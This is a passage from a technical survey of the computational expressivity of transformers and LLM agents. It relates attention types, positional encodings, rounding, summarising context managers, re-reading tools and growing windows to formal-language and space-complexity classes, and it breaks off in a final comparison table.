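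The language "the last symbol is a" is also outside the class, which is more surprising, since a DFA needs only two states for it. The DFA enters its accepting state at every a and leaves it at every other symbol. Larger formulas can handle more of these switches, but every fixed formula fails once there are enough. For example, no formula of depth K distinguishes (ab)^K from (ab)^K a, although their last symbols differ. The class does contain "the first symbol is a", because past logic can identify the first position as the only one with nothing before it. It can't identify the last position in the same way, because the mask hides later positions. The class also excludes (ab)^*, which consists of the empty string, ab, abab and so on, for the same reason that it excludes "the last symbol is a". This is the simplest language of matched brackets.

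These limits also hold for generating text. Past logic can express every next-token probability that such a transformer computes.

### Attention to a single position

Other theorists replace softmax with hard attention. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) studies heads that copy the vector of the highest-scoring position, or the rightmost such position if several tie. With strict masking and no positional encoding, these models recognise exactly the star-free languages, those that can be built from single symbols with union, concatenation and complement but without repetition. The language (ab)^* is star-free despite the star in its notation, because it is the complement of the set of strings that begin with b, end with a, or contain aa or bb.

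These models are stronger because of the tie-breaking rule. If a head at the end marker gives every position the same score, it picks the last symbol, so one layer can check whether the last symbol is a. More generally, the rule lets a head compute the operator "since", which together with the connectives defines all star-free languages. "φ since ψ" means that ψ was true at some earlier position and φ has been true at every position in between. To compute it, a head attends to the most recent position where ψ is true or φ is false, and checks whether ψ is true there.

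This advantage disappears if a head divides its weight equally among all the positions with the highest score. Li and Cotterell show that, at fixed precision, transformers with this kind of attention recognise the same languages as transformers with softmax attention.

If each position attends to at most one position, a transformer recognizes only regular languages, even without rounding. After each layer, the vector at a position depends on its previous vector and at most one other. If one layer produces N different vectors, the next produces at most N(N + 1). With an alphabet of three symbols, there are at most 12 different vectors after one layer and 156 after two, regardless of input length or weight precision. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* therefore states its upper bounds for arbitrary rational weights.

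No fixed number of layers is enough for a model of this kind to recognise every star-free language. For each k, Yang and colleagues consider the strings over {a, b, c} that contain k a's in a row once all the c's are deleted. The model needs k layers to recognise these strings.

Both kinds of model are weaker without the strict mask, when a position also attends to itself, as it does in most working transformers. In a string that begins with bb, a head then averages over one b at the first position and over two identical b's at the second. The results are equal in every layer, so the model cannot tell the two positions apart and cannot recognise the language "begins with bb". Yang and colleagues point out that a start marker can remove this obstacle, because the average then contains one vector that differs from the rest.

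### Information about positions

Positional encodings give the network each token's position. At fixed precision an encoding has finitely many values, so it adds statements about position to the logic, and the languages the network can recognise depend on which statements it adds. The original transformer used sines and cosines of the position. If their frequencies are rational, the values repeat, and Yang and colleagues show that transformers with hard attention then recognise exactly the regular languages in AC⁰. AC⁰ is the class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size, built from "not" gates and from "and" and "or" gates with any number of inputs. It contains the language of even-length strings, which is not star-free, but it does not contain parity.

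Some positional encodings allow a fixed-precision transformer to recognise languages that are not regular. Yang and colleagues use a one-bit encoding that is 1 only at the middle position of the string. With it, a model can recognise the strings #a^m#b^m# by checking that the symbols are in the right order and that the second # is in the middle. This language is not regular, for the same reason that a^n b^n is not. The network still stores a fixed number of bits per position, and the counting happens outside it, when the encoding is computed.

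Most current language models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair at position i by an angle θi, where θ differs from pair to pair. The product of a query at position i and a key at position j then depends on the distance i − j. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) finds that a transformer's expressivity depends on whether the rotations repeat.

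Suppose each θ is a rational fraction of a full turn, so that all pairs return to their starting angles after some number m of positions. The transformer then recognises exactly the languages of past logic extended by statements of the form "this position leaves remainder r when divided by m". A head finds the remainder by comparing the rotation at the current position with the rotation at a start marker. The model must look up its rotations in a table with m entries, because at fixed precision it cannot compute θi for arbitrarily large i. Such a model recognises the strings of even length and also (ab)^*, where every a must be at an odd position and every b at an even one. It still cannot recognise parity, which depends on the number of 1s, not their positions.

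In conventional rotary encoding, the fastest pair turns by one radian per position and the others turn more slowly. A full turn is 2π radians, so the rotations never repeat exactly, but they come close. After 710 positions, the fastest pair has made 113 full turns plus 0.00006 radians, whose cosine rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. Slower pairs can still distinguish positions 710 apart, but because there are finitely many pairs, all the pairs nearly return to their starting angles at some larger distance.

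This affects a head that should attend to the token exactly k steps back. In 32-bit arithmetic, softmax gives every other position a weight of exactly zero only if the best score exceeds the others by about 104. Conventional rotary encoding can maintain such a gap only over a limited range that depends on the precision. Jerad and colleagues therefore compare rotary encoding to attention limited to the last k tokens.

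All the models in the following table use strict masking, and all of them can recognise "an a and later a b".

| Attention | Position information | Last symbol is a | Even length | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| softmax | none | no | no | no |
| softmax | repeating rotations | no | yes | no |
| rightmost hard | none | yes | no | no |
| rightmost hard | sines with rational frequencies | yes | yes | no |

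### When the model rounds

The results for softmax also depend on whether the model rounds after every addition or only when a sum is complete. The difference shows up in a head at the end marker that attends equally to all n symbols, so that each weight should be 1/n.

Suppose first that the model rounds only the finished average. If the value is 1 for a and 0 for every other symbol, the head computes the exact proportion of a's and then rounds it, say to the nearest 0.1. A result of at least 0.5 means that at least 45 per cent of the symbols are a's. The language of such strings is not regular, because the more a's a prefix contains, the more b's can follow it. Every number the model stores has fixed precision, but computing the sum exactly requires a running count of the a's, which takes about log n bits.

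If the model also rounds each attention weight before using it, the count is lost for large enough n, because the weight 1/n rounds to zero, as in Li and Cotterell's step 3.

If the model rounds after every addition, the denominator can also be wrong. A sum of ones in 32-bit floating point stops growing at 2^24, like the counters in recurrent networks. After that, every weight is 2^−24 however long the input is, and none rounds to zero, so the bound in step 3 no longer holds. Suppose the value is 1 for a and −1 for b, and the input begins with 2^24 a's. The running total reaches 1 and stays there if more a's follow, because 1 + 2^−24 rounds back to 1. A b lowers it to 1 − 2^−24, and the next a raises it to 1 again. If the input continues bababa…, a model that accepts when the total is 1 alternates forever between rejecting and accepting, so its language is outside past logic. Li and Cotterell's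 example avoids this because a sum that is too large becomes infinite, which makes the weights zero.

Even so, such a model cannot count modulo 2. Adding a number and then rounding preserves order, so Nowak and colleagues' argument about state-space models also applies here.

Papers differ in which convention they adopt:

- Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, define a sum as a chain of additions in a fixed order, with rounding after each. They show that transformers with constant depth and constant precision then solve only problems in AC⁰. Earlier papers had given the larger class TC⁰, which adds gates that compute a majority. According to Li and colleagues, most of those results essentially cover only fixed-point addition, where sums are exact as long as nothing overflows.
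- *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) uses fixed-point numbers but also rounds after every step of a sum.
- *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* requires one fixed order of evaluation, as Nowak and colleagues do for recurrent networks.
- Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, round the attention weights and the finished output of each head. Their list of rounded quantities does not include partial sums.

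### Depth that grows with the input

The limits so far apply to models with a fixed number of layers. If the number of layers may grow in proportion to log n, transformers can recognise every regular language by combining neighbouring stretches of the input in pairs. For parity on 10110100, the parities of the four pairs of symbols are 1, 0, 1, 0. Combining these in pairs gives 1, 1, and combining those gives 0, so the number of 1s is even. For any other automaton, the network uses the map that each stretch defines on the states instead of its parity, and composes the maps of neighbouring stretches. After about log₂ n rounds, a single map covers the whole input.

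Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, do this with standard components. The difficult part is computing which position each position should attend to in each round. Their model repeats one block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and then applies nine final layers, with the same weights for every input length. If each length may have its own network, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough. By this formula, 32 layers can handle strings of up to 64 symbols, and 80 layers up to 262,144. The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 instead, which do not follow from the formula.

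This result requires precision that grows with input length, since the model computes with positions and needs about log n bits per number. Brösamle and Eckstein keep the precision low by giving each binary digit of the position its own coordinate, which lengthens the vectors instead of the numbers. The numbers passed between layers are −1, 0 or 1, and an extra feedforward network after each attention step rounds any value within 1/4 of one of these to that number. They calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is precise enough for up to about 10^38 tokens. Depth and width both grow in proportion to log n.

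Adding width alone is much less effective. Merrill and Sabharwal show that transformers of fixed depth stay inside TC⁰ even if their width grows as a power of n. Complexity theorists conjecture that some regular languages lie outside TC⁰, such as the one for multiplying permutations of five objects. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on a version of this task, with sequences of up to 1,024 permutations, and measured how many tokens into the sequence each model stayed at least 95 per cent accurate. Doubling that number took about 4.8 more layers, close to the four in the formula. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven tokens.

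## Transformers with a fixed window that keep a running summary

When the input is longer than a transformer's window of N tokens, a procedure outside the model selects what the model sees at each step. If only the window's contents carry information from one step to the next, the whole system has fixed memory, and the constant-space theorem applies to it just as it does to a recurrent network. Which regular languages the system can recognize depends on whether the model writes tokens while it reads.

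### A window that only slides

Suppose the window always holds the last N tokens and the model writes nothing until the input ends. Two inputs with the same last N tokens then get the same answer, so the model can recognize only definite languages. A language is definite if, for some fixed number m, the last m symbols of a string determine whether it belongs to the language. "The last symbol is a" and "the tenth symbol from the end is 1" are both definite. "The string contains an a" is not, because the a may have left the window. Parity isn't definite either, since flipping any bit changes the answer.

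Every definite language is regular, because a DFA's state can record the last m symbols. In the smallest DFA for a definite language, no non-empty string maps a set of two or more states onto itself. After enough symbols, the DFA's state therefore doesn't depend on where it started. The smallest DFA for "the string contains an a" lacks this property, because reading b leaves it in whichever of its two states it was in.

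A chain of thought, the text a model generates before its answer, doesn't help if it begins only after the input has ended. It can depend only on the tokens still in the window at that point, so the language the model recognizes remains definite however much it writes.

Some models restrict attention inside each layer instead of cutting the text. In k-local attention, each position attends only to the k positions before it. A vector reflects k earlier tokens after one layer and 2k after two, so with L layers the answer depends on at most the last L·k tokens. For 32 layers and k = 4,096, that is 131,072 tokens. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (Li and Cotterell, 2026) describes exactly which languages such models recognise at fixed precision without positional encodings. They are the languages definable in the logic of the previous section, with the operator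 P replaced by "φ was true at one of the previous k positions". For k = 1, these are exactly the definite languages.

Models with larger k recognize fewer languages, even though each head covers more tokens, because a head's output doesn't depend on the order of the tokens in its window. Take k = 2 and two long strings that alternate between a and b, one ending in ab and the other in ba. Away from the start, every a has one b and one a just before it, so all the a's have the same vector in every layer, and so do all the b's. The head at the end marker averages one a and one b in both strings, so the model can't distinguish them. If each position also carries its remainder modulo some m ≥ k, a head can pick out its immediate predecessor, and k no longer affects which languages the model can recognize. A smaller k can require more layers, because replacing one k-local head with 1-local heads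 may take up to k layers.

Li and Cotterell trained small models on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. Without positional encodings, models with only 1-local heads made no errors on the two definite languages, "ends in a" and "ends in ab", but failed to generalise on the other six. Models with 2-local or 4-local heads failed even on the definite languages, but succeeded on both when given rotary encoding.

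Li and Cotterell also combined 1-local heads with heads that attend to the whole input. The combined model can recognise "the last symbol is a" and (ab)^*, which whole-input heads can't recognise on their own. It still can't recognise parity or the language of brackets nested at most two deep.

### A running answer

A token that leaves the window can still affect the answer if the model has written something that depends on it. For parity, let the text begin with the token "even", and let the model write "even" or "odd" after each input symbol, according to the number of 1s so far. A window of two tokens is enough, since it holds the last answer and the new symbol. On the input 1101 the model runs four times:

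| Window | Token the model writes |
|---|---|
| even, 1 | odd |
| odd, 1 | even |
| even, 0 | even |
| even, 1 | odd |

The last token is the answer. The table is the transition function of the two-state parity automaton, with the written token as the state. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) gives the general construction. The model's vocabulary is an automaton's states and input symbols, and after each symbol the model writes the next state. A window of two tokens is therefore enough to recognize every regular language. Conversely, a model with a finite vocabulary and a finite window has finitely many possible window contents, which can serve as the states of an automaton.

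The construction needs a transformer that can compute any table of this kind. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, show that one layer is enough. Each token has its own coordinate, and two attention heads at the second position mix the two tokens in different proportions. For the window "even, 1", the first head gives a weight of 0.73 to "even" and 0.27 to "1", and the second head does the reverse. Taking 1.58 times the first mixture minus 0.58 times the second leaves "even" alone, and swapping the two mixtures in this formula leaves "1". The feedforward network has one unit for each possible pair of tokens, so four tokens require 16 units. Each unit adds the two matching coordinates and subtracts 1, which makes it positive only for its own pair. The output layer looks up the token that belongs to that pair. Constant precision is enough for all the arithmetic.

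A fixed-precision transformer that reads the whole input in one run can't recognise parity, but a one-layer model with a two-token window can, because it runs once per symbol and each run uses the token that the previous run produced.

### Model, decoding rule and context manager

In Viriyasuthee's construction the input arrives one symbol at a time. Cui and colleagues define a system that has the whole input from the start. It has three parts, which are the same for inputs of every length:

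- The transformer T turns the contents of a window of N tokens into a probability for each possible next token.
- The decoding rule D picks a token using these probabilities, for example the most probable one.
- The context manager C maintains a text, which at first is the input. At each step it selects the tokens for the window, and after the model has produced a token it updates the text.

The steps repeat until a stopping condition holds, and the system decides a language by producing a designated accept or reject token. Cui and colleagues contrast this with proofs that transformers are Turing-complete, most of which use a larger window or higher precision for longer inputs. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) discusses this point.

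The definition puts no limit on the context manager C, and a manager that can run Python programs makes the system Turing-complete whatever the model does. Cui and colleagues therefore analyse only simple managers. Apart from the text itself, a simple manager has N cells for the window and a constant number of other cells. It can do little more than remove tokens from the front of the text, add tokens and call the model.

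While the text has fewer than N − 1 tokens, the model receives all of it, and their summarising manager appends each new token. Once the text has N − 1 tokens or more, the manager takes the first N − 1, puts a summary instruction in front of them, and replaces them with the one token the model then writes. Here is parity again, with N = 5, the input 1101101, and S for the summary instruction.

| Text | Window | Token the model writes |
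|---|---|---|
| 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 | S 1 1 0 1 | odd |
| odd 1 0 1 | S odd 1 0 1 | odd |
| odd | odd | accept |

Each summary shortens the text by N − 2 tokens. For a longer summary, the manager can reserve up to half the window and let the model write several tokens. The position of the new token matters because a manager that appends every new token after the unread input gives the system the power of a Turing machine with linear space.

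### Why summarising needs only constant space

Cui and colleagues prove that a Turing machine with constant space can simulate any system with a summarising manager. One run of the model followed by the decoding rule is a function from N tokens to one token. There are finitely many possible windows, so the machine can compute this function in a fixed amount of space. The simulation then goes as follows:

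1. The machine copies tokens from the input to its work tape until the work tape holds N − 1 tokens or the input ends.
2. If the work tape holds N − 1 tokens, the machine puts the summary instruction in front of them and computes the model's output. It then erases everything except this one token and goes back to step 1.
3. If the input has ended and fewer than N − 1 tokens remain, the machine computes the model's next token, appends it and returns to step 1.

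At the start of each step of the system, the tokens on the work tape followed by the unread input are exactly the manager's text, so the machine always computes the model's output on the right window. In the example, after the first summary the work tape holds "odd" and 101 is still unread, which together make up the second text in the table. The work tape never needs more room than the window, a marker and one run of the model take up.

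The constant-space theorem implies that the system recognises a regular language. The input head only moves right, so the proof doesn't need Shepherdson's tables or any other way of removing leftward moves. The possible contents of the work tape are already the states of a DFA. Once the input ends, these contents determine whether the system accepts, so each state is either accepting or not. Cui and colleagues note in a conference poster that a longer chain of thought doesn't change this result.

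The proposition gives only an upper bound, but the running answer shows that summarising systems can recognise every regular language. A window of three tokens can hold the instruction, the current state and the next symbol, and the model writes the new state as the summary. The one-layer construction still works if the attention heads give the instruction a score so low that its attention weight rounds to zero. Systems with a summarising manager thus recognise exactly the regular languages.

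### Languages out of reach

Cui and colleagues list three languages that no such system can recognise. In each case there are infinitely many distinguishable prefixes.

- **Repetition**, the strings x#x. The continuation #x belongs after the prefix x and after no other prefix without a #.
- **Palindromes**, in the form x#x^R, where x^R is x written backwards. The continuation #x^R distinguishes x from every other such prefix.
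- **Binary addition**, the strings bin(x)#bin(y)#bin(z) with x + y = z. After bin(x), the continuation #0#bin(x) is correct, and it is wrong after the numeral of any other number.

A DFA can check binary addition if the input gives the three numbers column by column, starting with the last digits, because it only has to remember one carry bit. A summarising system can therefore check sums of any length in this order. If the numbers arrive one after another, the system has to fit the whole first number into its summary, so it cannot check sums of every length.

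### Summaries in deployed agents

The proposition describes a common design. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI ask the model for a summary when the conversation nears the window limit. The summary replaces the history, and the next summary builds on it. *MemDuet* (2026) applies a similar scheme, from the earlier system MemAgent, to questions about long documents. After each chunk of the document, the model writes a new memory based on the question, the chunk and the old memory. Chunk and memory sizes don't depend on document length, so a similar simulation works with chunks in place of single tokens.

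The model has to write a summary before it knows what the rest of the input will require. Tirmazi and colleagues treat this as a game in which one function compresses the history into at most B bits and a second function answers a later query from those bits alone. They prove that the smallest B for a given error rate equals the problem's one-way communication complexity, which is the number of bits that someone who knows only the history must send to someone who knows the query. If the queries are the possible continuations of a string and every answer has to be right, the smallest B again depends on the number of distinguishable prefixes, and a language with k classes needs log₂ k bits.

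Their result also applies to questions that have little to do with formal languages. Suppose an agent has seen a list of 1,000 software packages, out of about a million that exist, and must later say whether any given package was on it. Their bound implies that the agent's summary must hold at least 10,000 bits for the agent to always answer correctly.

Real summaries can fall well short of what their size allows. Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 items into the context of Anthropic's compaction service and told it that all later questions would be about whether an item was in the set. The error rate after compaction was close to that of random guessing and far higher than that of an equally large Bloom filter, a standard data structure for testing membership.

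Tirmazi and colleagues leave open how errors build up when an agent summarises repeatedly. For a regular language, repeated summarising need not lose any information the model needs. If the summary has room for the name of the current class of prefixes, the model can keep updating it correctly however long the input is, as it does with "even" and "odd".

### Can the system re-read what it has summarised?

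The simulation assumes that the system never returns to text it has summarised. Many agents keep the full transcript in storage, but Tirmazi and colleagues explain that these agents work from the summary because going back to the transcript for every query would be slow and expensive. They estimate that having Claude Fable 5 write a new 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes.

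The proof still covers an agent that never reads its transcript. Moving back and forth over the unchanged input would not let the agent recognise any more languages either, as long as the rest of its memory stays constant, because two-way finite automata also recognise only regular languages. This changes if the system can also reread its own text, because the stored text can then serve as a work tape that grows with the input. *Look Back to Reason Forward* (2025) moves in this direction with ReMemR1, an agent that updates a fixed-length memory as it reads but can also retrieve earlier versions of that memory, so the amount of stored text grows with the length of the document.

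### Does the system have to halt?

Cui and colleagues state their conclusion for systems that halt, but a summarising system may write for ever without giving an answer. The result still holds, as it does for constant-space Turing machines, because the DFA's state at the end of the input determines whether the system will ever accept.

### What random sampling changes

Cui and colleagues assume a deterministic decoding rule, such as always taking the most probable token, but also allow sampling with a fixed seed. The random-number generator then has a state that persists from token to token, but this state has a fixed size, so it only multiplies the number of states in the DFA.

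For other decoding rules, they suggest the convention for nondeterministic machines, under which the system accepts if some sequence of permitted tokens leads to acceptance. The language is still regular, because NSPACE(1) = REG. The same convention results from treating the system as a probabilistic automaton that accepts every string whose acceptance probability is above zero, and *Classical and quantum Merlin-Arthur automata* (2022) states that such automata recognise exactly the regular languages. But the convention is a bad fit for language models that sample from all their tokens. Softmax gives every token a positive probability unless rounding turns it into zero, so such a model could accept almost any input by chance. The convention makes more sense for samplers that exclude improbable tokens.

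If the model samples with fresh randomness at every step, it accepts each input with some probability. The same window always gives the same probabilities for the next token, so the system is a one-way probabilistic automaton whose states are the possible contents of the work tape. By Rabin's theorem on isolated cut-points, the conclusion of Cui and colleagues therefore also holds for sampling if the error probability stays below one half by at least a fixed margin for inputs of every length. If that margin shrinks towards zero on longer inputs, the language may be non-regular.

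Programs that use language models often discard an output they can't use and run the model again. This can let a system recognise non-regular languages even with bounded error. *Classical and quantum Merlin-Arthur automata* reports that probabilistic automata that may discard runs can recognise the strings a^n b a^n with bounded error. Freivalds's method for a^n b^n is a similar example, because one version starts again until it reaches a decision, and each restart can count as a discarded run. But each new run re-reads the input, so Dwork and Stockmeyer's time bound applies. For a non-regular language, the expected number of runs must grow faster than any power of the input length, on infinitely many lengths.

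## Re-reading, longer windows and external memory

A summarising system recognises only regular languages because its storage does not grow with the input. To recognise non-regular languages, a system needs storage that does grow, and the kind and amount of storage determine which languages it can recognise.

| Storage that grows with the input | What the system can recognise |
|---|---|
| one position in a read-only file | the regular languages |
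| several positions in a read-only file | the languages in logarithmic space |
| a text as long as the input that the system can rewrite | the languages in linear space |
| a window of s(n) tokens, where s(n) is at least n | the languages in space s(n) |
| a text or memory that can grow without limit | every language that a Turing machine can decide |

### Pointers into a file

Suppose an agent has to answer a question about a read-only file. A tool keeps one position in the file, and the agent can read the token there or move the position one token left or right. After each call, the agent keeps only a fixed number of tokens. The possible contents of its window are the states of a two-way finite automaton, and the tool's position is the input head. Two-way finite automata recognise only regular languages, so the agent can't recognise any others, however often it re-reads the file.

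Some additional commands add no computational power. If the tool can search for the next occurrence of a word, a two-way automaton can find the same place by scanning. If the tool accepts line numbers, each number has to fit in the window, so the agent can name only finitely many lines, and an automaton can reach any of them by counting. A command that jumps to the middle of the file does add power, because the tool uses the file's length to calculate the position. With it, the agent can recognise the strings #a^m#b^m#, as a transformer can when its positional encoding marks the middle.

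A second pointer that moves independently also lets the agent recognise more languages. To check x#x, the agent puts one pointer at the start of each half and moves both right in step. To check x#x^R, it starts the pointers at the two ends and moves them inwards. With three pointers, it can check binary addition by starting one at the last digit of each numeral and moving them left, remembering only the carry. Cui and colleagues list these three as languages that summarising systems cannot recognise.

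Juris Hartmanis proved in 1972 that two-way automata with several heads recognise exactly the languages in logarithmic space, if each automaton may have any fixed number of heads. A Turing machine can easily simulate such an automaton in logarithmic space because storing each head's position takes only about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits for a file of a million tokens.

In the other direction, the heads have to replace a work tape. We cut the tape at the work head into two stacks of bits and read each stack as a binary number, with the top of the stack as its last digit. The position of a head in the input stores the number. To pop a bit, the automaton halves the number. Suppose a head is at position 13, or 1101 in binary. A helper head starts at 0 and moves one step right for every two steps the first head moves left. The helper stops at 6, or 110, and the first head has one step left over, so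 the popped bit is 1. To push a bit, the automaton doubles the number and adds the bit. A stack with log₂ n bits needs one head, and a stack with c times as many bits needs about c heads.

An agent with a fixed model, a fixed window and k bookmarks in read-only files can therefore do whatever a machine with logarithmic space can do, provided k can be chosen to suit the task. The bookmarks have to be outside the window because a fixed window can't hold arbitrarily large numbers. If the window has S possible contents, the agent can be in about S · n^k different situations. A deterministic agent that hasn't answered after that many steps is in a loop, so if it answers at all, it does so in polynomial time.

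If the agent may also overwrite tokens without making the file longer, the file becomes a work tape with n cells, and the agent has linear space.

### A text that runs in a circle

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, obtain linear space without a file tool by changing where new tokens go. The window starts at the first N tokens of the text. The program appends the model's output to the end of the text, after any input the model has not read yet, and then moves the window forward by one token. For a text that fits into the window, this is ordinary decoding. For a longer text it is unusual, because the model has learned to predict the token right after its window, but its output is placed further along, at the end of the text.

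Hao Wang studied rules of this kind in 1963 under the name Lag systems. At each step, the system reads the first N symbols, appends the output of the matching rule and deletes the first symbol. If every rule appends exactly one symbol, the text keeps its length and can serve as a circular tape. A marker shows the position of the simulated Turing machine's head.

With a window of two tokens, a model that marks the head with a star can move the star left. If the second token in the window has the star, the model copies the first token and adds the star to it. If the first token has the star, the model copies it without the star.

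| Text | Window | Token the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| a b c* d | a b | a |
| b c* d a | b c* | b* |
| c* d a b* | c* d | c |
| d a b* c | d a | d |
| a b* c d | | |

After four steps the text is back in its original order, with the star one place further left. The full construction uses a second kind of marker to stop the star from moving again in the next round.

The star can't move right in the same way, because the model rewrites each token using only that token and its right-hand neighbour. Schuurmans and colleagues instead move the star left around the whole circle until it reaches the place just to the right of where it started. They stop it there with two markers that work like the hands of a clock. Each time the fast marker completes a circle, the slow one moves one place left. When the slow marker reaches the place just to the right of the star's starting point, the token there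 records its arrival and sends a signal around the circle that fixes the star in place.

For a text of n tokens, moving the star right takes n(n − 1)² + n + 1 runs of the model, while a leftward step of the Turing machine takes 2n. With 1,000 tokens, that is about a billion runs for the move to the right and 2,000 for the step to the left.

Cui and colleagues combine this result with their one-layer transformer, which can compute any function from two tokens to one. Every linear-space Turing machine therefore has an equivalent fixed system that uses a two-token window and appends its output to the end of the text. Conversely, the text never grows beyond its initial length, so a Turing machine can simulate the system in linear space by keeping the text on its work tape. Systems that append thus decide exactly the languages in DSPACE(n), and any fixed window of at least two tokens is enough.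 For example, a system that appends needs only a two-token window to check x#x for every x, which a summarising system can't do even with a million-token window.

One more kind of rule removes the linear-space limit. A delimiter # marks the end of the simulated tape. When the head reaches it, the model writes two tokens, a blank and a new #, before the window moves. This makes the text one token longer, so the Turing machine gets another cell whenever it needs one, and the system is Turing-complete.

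Schuurmans and colleagues also tested whether an existing language model could follow such rules. They converted Turlough Neary and Damien Woods's universal Turing machine, which has 15 states and two symbols, into a Lag system with 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. With a single prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly when it always chose the most probable token. The rules cover every window that can occur, so this finite test determines what the system does on inputs of every length.

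In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) reduced the number of rules to 1,857, all but 14 of which write a single token, and found a prompt with which a Llama 4 model followed all of them. They also obtained the result with untrained networks, including attention models and recurrent networks, by training an encoder that translates the rules' symbols into inputs for the network and a decoder that translates its outputs back. The networks only had to exceed a minimum size that depended on the architecture.

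Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a language model easier to program but does not expand what it can compute, and that failures on reasoning tests are due to prompting. Their own test requires a model to reproduce a table of 1,857 entries, and for the random networks a trained encoder and decoder help reproduce it. The experiments support only the narrower conclusion that a model that passes this test is universal if it runs inside this decoding scheme, where the unlimited memory is in the text outside the model. The same model inside a summarising agent can still recognise only regular languages.

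### External memory

A model with a fixed window can also read and write an external memory through a program. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, added an associative memory, which stores each value under a key, to Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B. The model could then simulate the same 15-state universal machine with a set of prompts and no change to its weights.

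The follow-up paper by Schuurmans and colleagues points out a weakness of this design, which is that a separate program did some of the computing itself by using regular expressions to interpret the model's output. Cui and colleagues add that the experiment tests whether a real model can carry out each step and does not construct the weights of a transformer that does so.

Qiao and colleagues give such a construction. Their agent has a memory that contains one string, at first the input, and repeats the following steps:

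1. A decision transformer reads the memory and decides whether to stop.
2. If the agent continues, a tool prepares the input for an execution transformer, which computes the next step of the simulated Turing machine.
3. Another tool writes the result into the memory.

For every Turing machine, some agent of this kind gives the same output on every input on which the machine halts. The tools run in linear time and are the same for all Turing machines. The transformers have constant depth, width proportional to the number of states times the number of tape symbols, and precision proportional to the logarithm of the number of states, so none of these depends on the length of the input. The agent simulates t steps of the machine in at most t + 1 decisions.

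However, the decision transformer reads the entire memory, which grows during the computation. The theorem therefore covers agents with fixed precision and a growing window. The growth may be avoidable, since the decision transformer only checks whether the halting state occurs in the memory, and a simple tool could do that.

### Windows that grow with the input

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, let the length of a sliding window of the latest tokens grow with the input length n. They define WINDOW[s(n)] as the class of problems that a transformer with fixed precision and a fixed number of parameters can solve with a window of O(s(n)) tokens, if it may write as many tokens as it needs before it answers. They prove that WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)] for every non-decreasing s with s(n) ≥ n.

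In one half of the proof, a Turing machine simulates the transformer by keeping the last s(n) tokens on its tape, computing the next token, and then replacing the oldest token with the new one.

For the other half, the transformer simulates a Post machine, a finite automaton with a queue. At each step, a Post machine removes the symbol at the front of the queue, appends one at the back and changes its state. It can store a Turing machine's tape in the queue as a circle. In the transformer, the window is the queue, and each token consists of a symbol and a state. A single attention head copies the symbol from the oldest token. The newest token supplies the state, and the feedforward network looks up the next symbol and state. The model writes both as a new token, and the oldest token leaves the window.

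A small Post machine can count in binary. Its queue holds # and a binary number with the last digit first. On each pass it adds 1, using its state to record whether there is a carry. Here the window has four tokens and the number is 3, or 011, which appears as 1 1 0.

| Window, oldest symbol first | State | Symbol written | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| # 1 1 0 | no carry | # | carry |
| 1 1 0 # | carry | 0 | carry |
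| 1 0 # 0 | carry | 0 | carry |
| 0 # 0 0 | carry | 1 | no carry |

The window now contains # 0 0 1, which represents 4. With a window of 101 tokens, the same transformer can count through 2^100 numbers. Only the positional encoding has to change, because it marks the newest and oldest tokens in the window. Li and Wang give a formula for it. If the input is shorter than the window, the model first writes blanks until the window is full.

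In this construction the window grows with the memory a computation needs, while earlier proofs required a window that grows with the running time. The difference can be very large for planning problems such as Sokoban, which need only polynomial space but, as complexity theorists widely believe, more than polynomial time. However, the new construction needs a longer chain of thought. To simulate t steps of a Turing machine with s cells, the transformer writes about t · s tokens, because every step may require moving the whole queue around once.

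The theorem would be false without the condition s(n) ≥ n. A fixed-window model that starts writing only after its input ends recognises only definite languages, as the previous section describes. Parity is not definite but can be recognised in constant space, so WINDOW[1] is smaller than SPACE[1]. Li and Wang also count the cells that hold the input as space, which makes no difference when s(n) ≥ n but would rule out constant space.

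### Summaries that grow

Brösamle and Eckstein study summarised chain of thought, in which a model writes its reasoning in segments. Each segment ends with a summary, and the next begins with only that summary in the window. This resembles the summarising systems of the previous section, except that the first segment contains the whole input and the summaries have no fixed length. To simulate a Turing machine, the model writes one token per step and then a summary that lists the complete tape, the state and the head positions.

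The number of steps in a segment is proportional to the length of the summary or input at its beginning. If the model summarised much more often, it would spend most of its tokens copying the tape, and if it summarised much less often, the segments would be much longer than the tape. With this choice, the window needs about s tokens for a machine that uses s cells, and the total number of tokens is proportional to t + n.

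As in their construction for regular languages, the numbers have low precision, and depth and width grow logarithmically, here in the space. Much of the depth is used to find which symbol is currently in a cell. The model does this by binary search for the last token that wrote to the cell, which takes one layer for each binary digit of a position.

By contrast, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, construct one transformer of fixed size that can compute every computable function if the prompt contains a suitable program, but its precision has to grow. The following table compares the constructions, up to constant factors, for a Turing machine that takes t steps and uses s cells, including those for the input.

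| Construction | Depth and width | Bits per number | Window | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue in the window | fixed | fixed | s | t · s |
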